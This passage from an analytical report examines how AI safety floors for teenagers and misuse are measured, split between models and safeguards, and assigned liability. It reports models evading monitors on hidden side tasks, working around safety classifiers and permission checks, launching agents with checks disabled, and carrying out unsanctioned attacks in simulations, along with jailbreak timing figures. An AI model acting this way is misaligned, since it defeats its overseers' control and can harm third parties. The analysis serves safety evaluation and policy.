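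On this reasoning, separate floors work best where the adult rules are nearly safe enough for a teenager or where a mistake does little damage, and worst where the adult product offers what the teenage floor forbids. OpenAI faced this problem with "adult mode", its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. In January 2026 the company's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder, partly because minors would find ways round the protections. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March, citing other priorities as well as internal concerns and technical problems. Postponing it was the right decision, because a 12% miss rate matters far more once the adult version provides sexual content on request.

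### Testing the teenage version

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, supports separate versions for minors in principle. It tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before the teenage version launched and half after. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Common Sense Media describes the teenage version of ChatGPT as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for certain accounts, not a separate model. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* likewise says that the main content setting adds safeguards to responses and doesn't create a separate mode. Google seems to have made a similar choice. *Google Gemini dubbed 'high risk' for kids and teens* reports that Common Sense Media judged that Gemini's under-13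 and teenage tiers appeared to be the adult product.

Putting safeguards around an adult model is a reasonable way to withhold content from teenagers. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual or romantic roleplay, and it generally gave no self-harm methods or extreme diet plans. It did worse when a good answer had to include something a filter can't add, such as a helpline number or a question about whether the user was safe.

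To test this, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts about mental health and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds, before and after the launch.

| What the answer did, on the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
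| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media's floor is for 95% of answers on its most serious subjects to give any resource, and ChatGPT missed it on three out of five: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. This result depends partly on the definition of a resource, which excludes trusted adults, although a parent may be the best person for a thirteen-year-old to tell and the Under-18 Principles themselves stress offline support. But some results are hard to defend under any definition. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on depression.

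ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, although none of them warranted one. Teenagers who see a referral under every answer may stop reading the referrals.

The tests don't show that the launch made ChatGPT less safe overall. The three-point fall in "any resource" amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance, and clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound and in some areas better than before. The two rounds of tests also took place weeks apart, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain the differences. Both rounds of the crisis test used teenagers' accounts, which already had some protections before August. The figures therefore compare an older teenage version with a newer one, and don't measure how much safer either is than the adult version. To measure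 that, testers would have to send the same prompts from adult and teenage accounts in the same week.

ChatGPT also broke some of OpenAI's written rules for teenagers. In both rounds, when a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused one roleplay about a person threatening themselves with a gun, but began the scene in the next sentence. It turned down "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the user's partner. A company that cites its rules as evidence of a higher floor for minors still has to measure whether the model follows them.

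The testers found no difference between accounts registered to a thirteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. One set of rules for that range will be too loose for some users or too strict for others. Dividing the range would make age prediction harder, because the predictor would have to distinguish thirteen-year-olds from sixteen-year-olds as well as seventeen-year-olds from eighteen-year-olds.

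### Can the system notice a thirteen-year-old?

Common Sense Media also tested age prediction over seven days, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Its testers behaved like young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats and asking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

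If a predictor identified 90% of minors like these, it would miss three accounts in a row only once in a thousand tries. So the system probably does much worse on such accounts than on minors in general. Seven days may be too short, since OpenAI's predictor relies partly on patterns over time and its estimates can change. But the company also promised to apply the teenage rules when it had incomplete information, and a week of history plus a user who says they are 13 seem to qualify. These accounts are too few to give an error rate for the whole service, but they show that the model writing the answers can receive evidence of a user's age while the rest of the system still treats the user as an adult.

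One improvement would be to trigger a check when the chat contains a clear statement of age. This would produce false positives, because adults write dialogue for children and parents type their children's questions, but the system could ask the user to confirm their age before changing anything. The check would mostly catch teenagers who weren't trying to hide their age, because those who knew about the trigger would stop mentioning it.

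Alerts to parents can also arrive late or not at all. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and played teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within the hour.

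OpenAI disputes these findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The testers replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that. OpenAI's objection weakens the result on new accounts, but it does not apply to the results on crisis answers or age prediction. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.

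Even perfect alerts would reach only families that had linked their accounts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. All these tests used adults playing teenagers from written descriptions. A real teenager might approach a crisis less directly, after months of ordinary homework questions, which would be harder to detect and to test.

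### Excluding minors or checking everyone

Anthropic requires users of claude.ai to be at least 18, so it doesn't have a teenage version. Its constitution still tells Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume a user is a minor from inconclusive evidence. This is necessary because the age limit doesn't protect minors who get past it. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated several chatbots, including Claude, an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking emotional support.

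Exclusion also makes each false positive more harmful. If the invented service banned the users it flagged, the 45,000 adults would lose the whole product until they proved their age, instead of just getting more cautious answers. The 90,000 minors would lose it too, and some would move to a chatbot with weaker protections. Exclusion can also be partial. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats but left them other ways to make stories with its characters. This makes sense where the conversation itself is the main risk, though the company still has to know who is under 18.

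Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. In the invented example, that would protect every minor who couldn't cheat the check. But if 40% of the 900,000 adults verified, 360,000 people would have handed over a selfie or an ID, and the other 540,000 would be under the teenage rules, twelve times as many as with the predictor. For erotica, this burden on adults seems fair, because those who want it can verify and the rest lose nothing. For ordinary questions about health, it is much too great. A company could therefore require proof of age for a few features and rely on prediction for everything else.

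California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, already distinguishes between minors and adults. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, companies have little reason to find out which of their users are young. It is also unclear, for the test accounts above, whether an operator "knows" that a user is 13 if its chatbot has just said so. A newer California law will require privacy settings, including those for personalised advertising, to protect teenagers by default, according to Common Sense Media.

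Senators from both parties have sponsored the federal GUARD Act, which was still a bill in March 2026. It would ban minors from companion chatbots and require age verification, as *OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns* (2026) reports. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly give children chatbots capable of sexual content. Compulsory verification would remove most of the guesswork about age, but every adult who wanted to use a companion chatbot would have to give up some privacy.

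## When does moving a floor hide risk, and how could one tell?

Moving a floor from the model to its safeguards can hide risk if the developer tests the guarded product and overlooks harm that occurs elsewhere. Similarly, a chatbot's teenage version can pass every test while a tenth of minors use the adult version. To check for hidden risk, the developer can estimate the residual risk, meaning the harm still expected after all safeguards have acted, for every route by which people reach the model, and add up the results.

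### Adding up the residual risk

For each route k, let n_k be the number of harmful attempts in a year, m_k the share that the model mishandles, c_k the share of those mistakes that the safeguards stop, and h_k the average harm from an attempt that succeeds. The residual risk is

R = Σ n_k × m_k × (1 − c_k) × h_k.

In the example below, a company offers one model through four routes, and every harmful answer does one unit of harm.

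| Route | Harmful attempts | Model's miss rate | Safeguards' miss rate on those | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 50 |
| Company's own API | 4,000 | 5% | 10% | 20 |
| API for customers whose data the company doesn't store | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Another company's cloud, with no classifier | 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| All | 16,000 | 5% | about 16% | 130 |

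Overall, 0.8% of attempts succeed, so the company meets a floor of 99% harmless responses. On the cloud, 5% succeed, five times what the floor allows. The cloud gets one attempt in sixteen but accounts for 38% of the harm. If its attackers were organised groups that did ten times as much damage with each answer, the cloud's share would be 86%. Combining the routes into one figure lets good results in the app offset bad ones on the cloud, as in any weighted trade-off, so the company needs a limit for each route as well as for the total.

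*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed version. Clymer and Weinbaum's group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The group multiplies the number of misuse attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They do this for a world without the AI model and for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds.

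Their calculation treats safeguards as delays. Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful answers from the system, and experts estimate how many attackers would be willing to spend that long. In a hypothetical example, a weapons project takes ten weeks without AI, four with an unguarded model and seven with a guarded one, because getting round the safeguards takes three. Each year, 100 people would spend at least four weeks on it, 30 of them at least seven and 20 of them at least ten. If everyone who spends long enough succeeds, the unguarded model adds 80 successes a year to the 20 that would happen without AI, and the guarded one adds 10.

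The guarded model in this example prevents 70 attacks, even though it eventually gives persistent attackers everything they ask for. The simple formula leaves out that benefit because it counts every leaked answer as a harm. That formula is better suited to harms an attacker can cause with a single answer, while the calculation by Clymer and colleagues is better for projects that need dozens of answers.

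### How risk drops out of the accounts

The easiest way to lose sight of risk is to leave out a route that has no safeguard. If the invented company tested only its app, it would report that 0.5% of harmful attempts succeed and miss the 5% on the cloud. A fallback model is also a route. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers they can resend a request to the older Sonnet 4, which has different safeguards, if the weapons filters block it. Some blocked requests will be harmful, so a company that offers a fallback should give it its own row in the table.

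Risk is also hidden when a topic lies outside the classifier's scope. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, testers needed about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests. They needed about ten minutes to do so on other harmful topics with the same model. A company could truthfully publish the five-hour result and leave readers thinking it applied to all harmful topics.

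In the invented app, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 harmful attempts concern weapons and 8,000 concern fraud, and the classifier covers only weapons. Attackers get 10 harmful answers about weapons and 400 about fraud. The harmless response rate is 99.5% in a test on weapons alone, but 95.9% across all topics. The company may have set the right priorities, because one answer about weapons could do more damage than 400 scam emails. It should explain this reasoning openly, include its estimates of h, and not present the 99.5% as the app's safety score.

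Sometimes the model gets worse while the system's score holds steady. In the comparison of Anthropic's app and API, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Fable 5 without a system prompt but hardly any more with one. Something similar happened in Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of AI. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be 1.6 to 2.1 times as successful at this as Mythos Preview, but it had also upgraded the monitor. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it, while Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% in both conditions against the old one. The results for the model and monitor together therefore hide most of the model's improvement at evading monitors.

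Two systems with identical scores can carry very different risks if the safeguard sometimes fails. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on 10–20% of days or fewer. The next table assumes the classifier stops nothing on those days.

| System | Harmful answers on a normal day | Average if the classifier fails one day in ten | Average if it fails one day in five |
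|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses 5%, classifier stops 95% of those | 0.25% | about 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Model misses 2.5%, classifier stops 90% of those | 0.25% | about 0.5% | 0.7% |

Only the system with the better model stays under a 1% limit in the last column. The real figures could be higher, because a jailbreak that defeats the classifier may also defeat the model's own refusals, and attackers will concentrate their attempts on the days when the jailbreak works. But Anthropic found that most jailbreaks also made the answers less useful.

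A developer who multiplies the model's miss rate by the classifier's will also understate the risk if the two share errors. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap in their errors.

No version of this accounting captures everything, since people can combine harmless-looking answers into something harmful outside the filter's view.

### Clouds, unstored data and internal use

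Developers often sell access to their models through other companies' clouds, where the safeguards may differ. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models would meet the same standard there. Its safeguards report says the company documented this internally but kept the details confidential. Anthropic also planned to keep an inventory of its models on different surfaces, test whether safeguards performed consistently across them, and review the safeguards before offering a model on a new surface or allowing customers to fine-tune it. These are the right checks, but an outsider can't fill in the cloud's row without the results.

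When a company stores no data for a customer, its real-time classifiers still work, but it can't review past conversations. The persistent attacker in the earlier example had about a 53% chance of at least one success in 100 requests. If reviewers with access to past conversations closed the account after 20 requests, the chance would be about 14%. The company also loses a way to find what its safeguards missed, because classifiers that run later can be slower and more accurate than those that must keep up with a conversation.

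The formula has to be read differently for internal use, because most employees aren't attackers. Here n is the number of tasks employees give the model, and m is the share in which it does something unauthorised. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks disabled. Together these were fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 cases in ten million completions.

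OpenAI requires Astra-based models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them, which is in effect a floor for internal release. It also monitors every internal task in which the model has tools, including its written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't yet comply with these rules.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation that also contained tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra may have learned to respect the limits in one kind of task but not in another, so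 a developer shouldn't estimate m for all internal use from one favourable test.

Outside testers can also reveal hidden risk. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks. The user can therefore reduce c to zero for those safeguards, so any floor on harmful abilities has to hold in the weights themselves.

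Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to lower one such ability before releasing its open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The company then tested how often the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The removal reduced the ability only slightly, so the released model would still fail almost any floor that requires a model to lack this skill.

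Filtering training data may work better in other subjects. In October 2026, AISI found that it was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users might undo it. A developer that relies on filtering should try to restore the missing ability and then test the model again, since an attacker with the weights can do the same.

Moonshot argued that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it would not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Estimates of the general lag are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a combined index of benchmark scores and identifies the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.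 The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity, AISI estimated in July that recent open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

These lags limit how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. A classifier that withholds help for four months may be very useful if defenders use that time to fix their software. After that, its false positives become harder to justify, because attackers can get similar help elsewhere while honest users are still blocked. General benchmark scores are only a rough guide to when this happens, so a developer should compare models on the ability it is withholding.

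The same reasoning can leave risk out of every company's reports. Suppose attackers would succeed 20 times a year without AI, 60 times with the best open model, and 65 times if a guarded closed model were also available. With both models available, there are 45 more successes than there would be without AI, but the closed model adds only five to what the open model already allows. Both figures are correct, and the closed model's developer will be tempted to publish only the five. If every developer does this, each can claim to add little while the public faces 65 successful attacks a year, so a release report should give both figures.

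### How developers and testers judge safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report set no numerical limit on risk because the company thought nobody could yet quantify the danger of AI-assisted weapons with solid real-world statistics. Instead, the company identified the most likely paths to harm and required significant obstacles on each. The report's strongest evidence came from the public challenge described earlier, in which the four people who got past every level needed at least 33 hours each and about 50 on average. The answers they obtained were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, though the participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

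That evidence came from earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, both of which could make them easier to bypass. Anthropic acknowledged this and ran automated tests on the new classifiers, which blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. A developer has to measure both robustness and over-refusal on the system it releases, because robustness in one system and low over-refusal in another don't show that either system meets both floors.

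The report also describes tests of how well Anthropic could repair its classifiers. Training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour and testing it took one or two more, although deployment could take days. The repair also made the system block more harmless graduate-level biology questions, 21.5% instead of 17.9%. A company that rushes a fix should therefore check its other floor before declaring the problem solved.

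In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating individual jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with industry partners. It has four parts:

| Part of the rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack |
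| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain it |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At the time, a jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. It would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

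In the formula, capability gain mainly affects h, the harm per success, and the other three parts mainly affect how many attackers succeed. The scale gives companies and governments a common way to decide how urgently to respond. But it rates jailbreaks one at a time, so it can't be used to tell whether a floor still holds. In the invented example, an attacker on the unguarded cloud doesn't need a jailbreak because there is no classifier to get past, so a company could have an excellent record on this scale and still have a large gap.

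AISI's guidance covers the whole set of safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan, from specifying the attackers and harms of concern to arguing that the tested safeguards are sufficient. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers should tie test results to limits on risk, keep testing after release, and revisit their assumptions as attackers and models change.

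AISI's own tests show why one round of testing before release isn't enough. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have fixed the problem, but AISI's published result describes the system before these changes. In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, estimates based on how many hours people need will soon be too optimistic.

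### What a release rule could require

A company that moves a floor should publish the model's own score beside the system's, for the same requests and for every new version. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its outside safeguards, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model refused only 75% while its system score stayed the same, readers would know that the system was relying more on its classifiers.

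The company should also list every route, including cloud platforms, fallback models, customers with special privacy terms, its own staff and outside testers. Where it hasn't measured a route's safeguards, it should write "unknown" and assume in the total that they stop nothing. This gives the company a reason to measure them, because almost any result would improve its score.

A company should measure the safeguards' miss rate on requests that the model mishandled. Collecting 300 of these takes about 6,000 harmful test requests if the model mishandles 5%, and about 60,000 if it mishandles 0.5%. A company whose model rarely mishandles harmful requests could save effort by using stronger attacks, as long as it reported those results separately from results on ordinary harmful requests.

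Next, the company should say what happens if the safeguards fail. The attackers in the four-route example make about 1,300 attempts in 30 days. If every safeguard failed for that long, the model would give about 66 harmful answers, half as many as in a normal year. Let B be the most harm the company will accept during a failure, n the number of attempts per day, d the number of days until it restores the safeguards or cuts off access, and h the harm per success. The model's own miss rate then has to satisfy

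m ≤ B / (n × d × h).

If the company will accept 40 harmful answers and needs 30 days to respond, m can be at most about 3%. If it can respond in three days, m can be as high as 30%. The company can therefore move the 99% floor to the system, but it has to keep a lower floor on the model, which is 97% in the slower case. Attempts may also increase sharply once attackers hear of the failure, so the company should use a higher n than usual.

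Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure over a longer period. In their example, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to use it. A company that promised to correct the problem within one month would have acted in time. They warn that this reasoning fails for attacks that take only a few days, and it probably fails for many cyberattacks.

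If a classifier crashes, the system can either answer without it or stop answering, and the company has to choose which in advance. Anthropic's 2025 report treats a period when harmful requests get answered because the output classifier is down as worse than one when a universal jailbreak is available. Stopping is safer, but if the classifier were down 1% of the time, outages alone would use up half of a 2% allowance for refusing harmless requests.

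Finally, the company's permission to rely on the safeguards should expire on a set date unless it repeats the tests. Anthropic promised in 2025 to reassess its argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days if it learned of a change that seriously weakened the argument. A year is too long when open models catch up in three to six months and automated attacks are improving. Three months would be more reasonable for cybersecurity, with an earlier review after any serious jailbreak, new route or change of model.

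### Objections to publishing the accounts

The tests would cost a lot because expert testers are expensive and every additional route, topic and language needs its own harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues also worry that overly cautious evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A company can reduce the cost by testing identical safeguards once and only spot-checking them on other routes. It can also concentrate on subjects where a single successful harmful request would do great harm, since the full accounting isn't worth the money when the only risk is a few rude answers.

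A harder problem is that nobody knows how many harmful attempts there are or how much harm each causes. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Many decisions don't need exact inputs. If there were anywhere from 500 to 2,000 attempts on the invented cloud, that route would account for 24% to 56% of all harmful answers, and installing a classifier there would be worthwhile throughout that range. Claims that the total risk is below some absolute limit are much less reliable, and a company should give a range for them.

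Disclosure can also help attackers. Anthropic redacted its 2025 report partly for this reason, and OpenAI withholds some details of Astra's safeguards. If the invented company published its table today, attackers would move to the cloud. It should give the full accounts to an independent tester immediately, but publish the cloud's figure only once it has installed a classifier or a fixed deadline has passed, whichever comes first. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, and AISI has explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how far that practice could apply to AI safeguards.

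This objection is weaker when the published miss rates are for gaps that attackers can easily find themselves. If an attacker can jailbreak the model in ten minutes on a topic outside the classifier's scope, secrecy delays them very little, while a hospital or school choosing a product may never learn that the safeguards don't cover that topic.

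## Who answers for a failure when a floor is split between companies?

When a model provider moves a floor from the model to the system, other companies often run part of that system. After a failure, the firm that built the product usually has to answer to its customers, and the provider may cut off the firm's access, but neither consequence settles who should have prevented the harm. The main European and Californian laws on AI models focus the provider's duties on very large risks, so a chatbot that harms one student or child is mostly a matter for contracts, consumer protection and lawsuits.

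### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers for important tasks. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies them to machine learning. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to have caused the result. The second is that developers treat bugs as inevitable, and so as nobody's fault. The third is that people blame the computer itself, and the fourth is that companies keep the rights to their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

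A floor can strengthen the second barrier. A developer whose floor is to stop 99% of harmful requests has disclosed in advance that one in a hundred may get through. That disclosure is honest, and any realistic floor allows some errors, but somebody still has to answer to anyone harmed by them.

The third barrier failed as a defence in a 2024 case against Air Canada. The airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

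Nissenbaum's problem of many hands can arise within one company. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined the problem in chains of companies in 2023, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites them for the point that responsibility for modular AI systems falls on many actors instead of one organisation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains how knowledge of a risk gets lost along such a chain. One company may know about the risk but keep it confidential. Another may create a risk without noticing. A risk may also come from how two companies' technologies interact, so it appears only when somebody uses the finished product.

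### One failure, four parties

Suppose the algebra tutor from the earlier example gets its model through a cloud platform. The student, who has failed his exam again, writes that he sees no point in going on. The tutor tells him to stay positive and sets another equation. Later that night, the student injures himself.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
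| Model provider | Training, and any instructions or classifiers supplied with the model | Its own test results, but little of the traffic on the cloud | That the model met its floors before release |
| Cloud platform | Who gets an account, which filters run, how long logs last | The conversation, if its privacy terms allow it to look | Reliable service and confidentiality |
| Tutoring firm | The system prompt, the intended users, what happens after a warning sign | The student's account and full history | Help with algebra, and compliance with the provider's usage policy |
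| Student | What he types | Only the answers | To follow the terms of use |

All three companies have a plausible defence. The provider encouraged developers to add their own safeguards for users in distress. The cloud platform had promised not to read its customers' conversations. The tutoring firm bought a model with high published safety scores and had not foreseen that an algebra product would need instructions about suicide.

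In this failure, knowledge gets lost in all three ways. The provider may know from its tests that the model does worse in long conversations without a system prompt, but the firm may never have read the result. The firm doesn't know that its instruction to be encouraging is a risk. The instruction may also be harmless with one model but harmful with another that already tends to agree with people.

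Dividing the blame into percentages doesn't help much, because either company could have supplied the same safeguard. Suppose good instructions from either the provider or the firm would cut the tutor's failures from 40 to 6 in every 100 conversations about suicide, and a second copy would add nothing. The consumer app's instructions produced the same reduction for Fable 5.1.

| Who adds the instructions | Failures per 100 conversations |
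|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 |
| Provider only | 6 |
| Tutoring firm only | 6 |
| Both | 6 |

If neither the provider nor the firm acts, 34 failures occur that either could have prevented alone, so each can truthfully point out that the other could have prevented them. Each also has a reason to do nothing beforehand, because its own work makes no difference if the other company acts.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the company that uses the AI. These criteria conflict here because the firm knows more about the student, while the provider knows more about the model and can prevent the harm with less work. If 500 small firms each need two days to write and test the instructions, the total is 1,000 days, while the provider might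 need only 20 days to do it once for all of them. This is a good reason to make the provider responsible for the default and the firm responsible for anything it changes.

### The teddy bear

The best-documented case of this kind involves Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore and powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, published tests of AI toys. *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), from PIRG's New York affiliate NYPIRG, covers four of them, some of which discussed sexual topics or where to find matches and knives. According to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), Kumma described how to find and light matches, and it talked in depth about sexual matters when the researchers prompted it.

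FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that the company then suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18.

Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced it was selling its toys again, and Futurism found that customers could choose between two versions of GPT-5.1 to power Kumma. PIRG retested the bear and found it had improved, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

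FoloToy deserves most of the blame for the original failure. It knew its talking teddy bear was for children, while a model provider often has to guess whether a user is a child. FoloToy also chose a general-purpose model, decided what instructions to give it, and could have run PIRG's tests before selling any bears.

OpenAI knew less about the product but had more power over it. It told Ars Technica that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that it runs classifiers to help ensure its services don't harm minors. In Kumma's case, these safeguards did not lead to a suspension until an outside group had bought the toy and talked to it. OpenAI could then act within days because the model ran on its servers, whereas nobody could have cut off the bear if it had run on downloaded weights.

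The repair is harder to judge than the failure because FoloToy changed the model and carried out an audit at about the same time. The better results could come from GPT-5.1, new instructions, a new filter or all three, and neither parents nor other toy makers who want to avoid the same mistake can tell which. In January 2026 more than 100 organisations, experts and family members wrote to AI toy companies about this lack of information. Fairplay (2026), the children's advocacy group that led the letter with PIRG, complained that companies disclose too little about their models, testing and safeguards.

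A provider may not know which products contain its model. When reporters asked about another toy maker, Alilo, OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with the company, had seen no API activity from its domain, and was investigating whether Alilo was using its API. The lack of activity from Alilo's domain doesn't rule this out, because a manufacturer can use a contractor's account or buy access through another firm. If Alilo's toys do use an OpenAI model, OpenAI's policy applies to a company that it can't identify in its own records.

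Providers could ask more questions at sign-up. PIRG went through the process at five companies in March 2026. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions and required little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models.

Asking developers whether their product is for children takes almost no effort, though it is a weak check because a careless toy maker can lie. If a developer says yes, the provider can automatically switch on stricter safeguards. If the developer falsely says no, the provider has clear evidence of who broke the agreement, whereas a provider that never asked has a weaker excuse for not knowing.

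Regulators are a slower remedy. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, to seek injunctions against deceptive marketing of AI toys and to punish violations of children's privacy. According to the letter, a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results. Even allowing for duplicates, an agency can't investigate that many toys one at a time, but a handful of providers may supply the models for most of them.

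### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test the model, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

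A company that builds a system on the model has its own duties, which are heaviest for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A business that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions and monitor how it works. If that business puts its own name on the system or substantially changes it, it also takes on the builder's duties. Companies that offer a chatbot outside the high-risk categories have much lighter obligations, chiefly to make clear that people are talking to a machine. The Commission has sought to postpone the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

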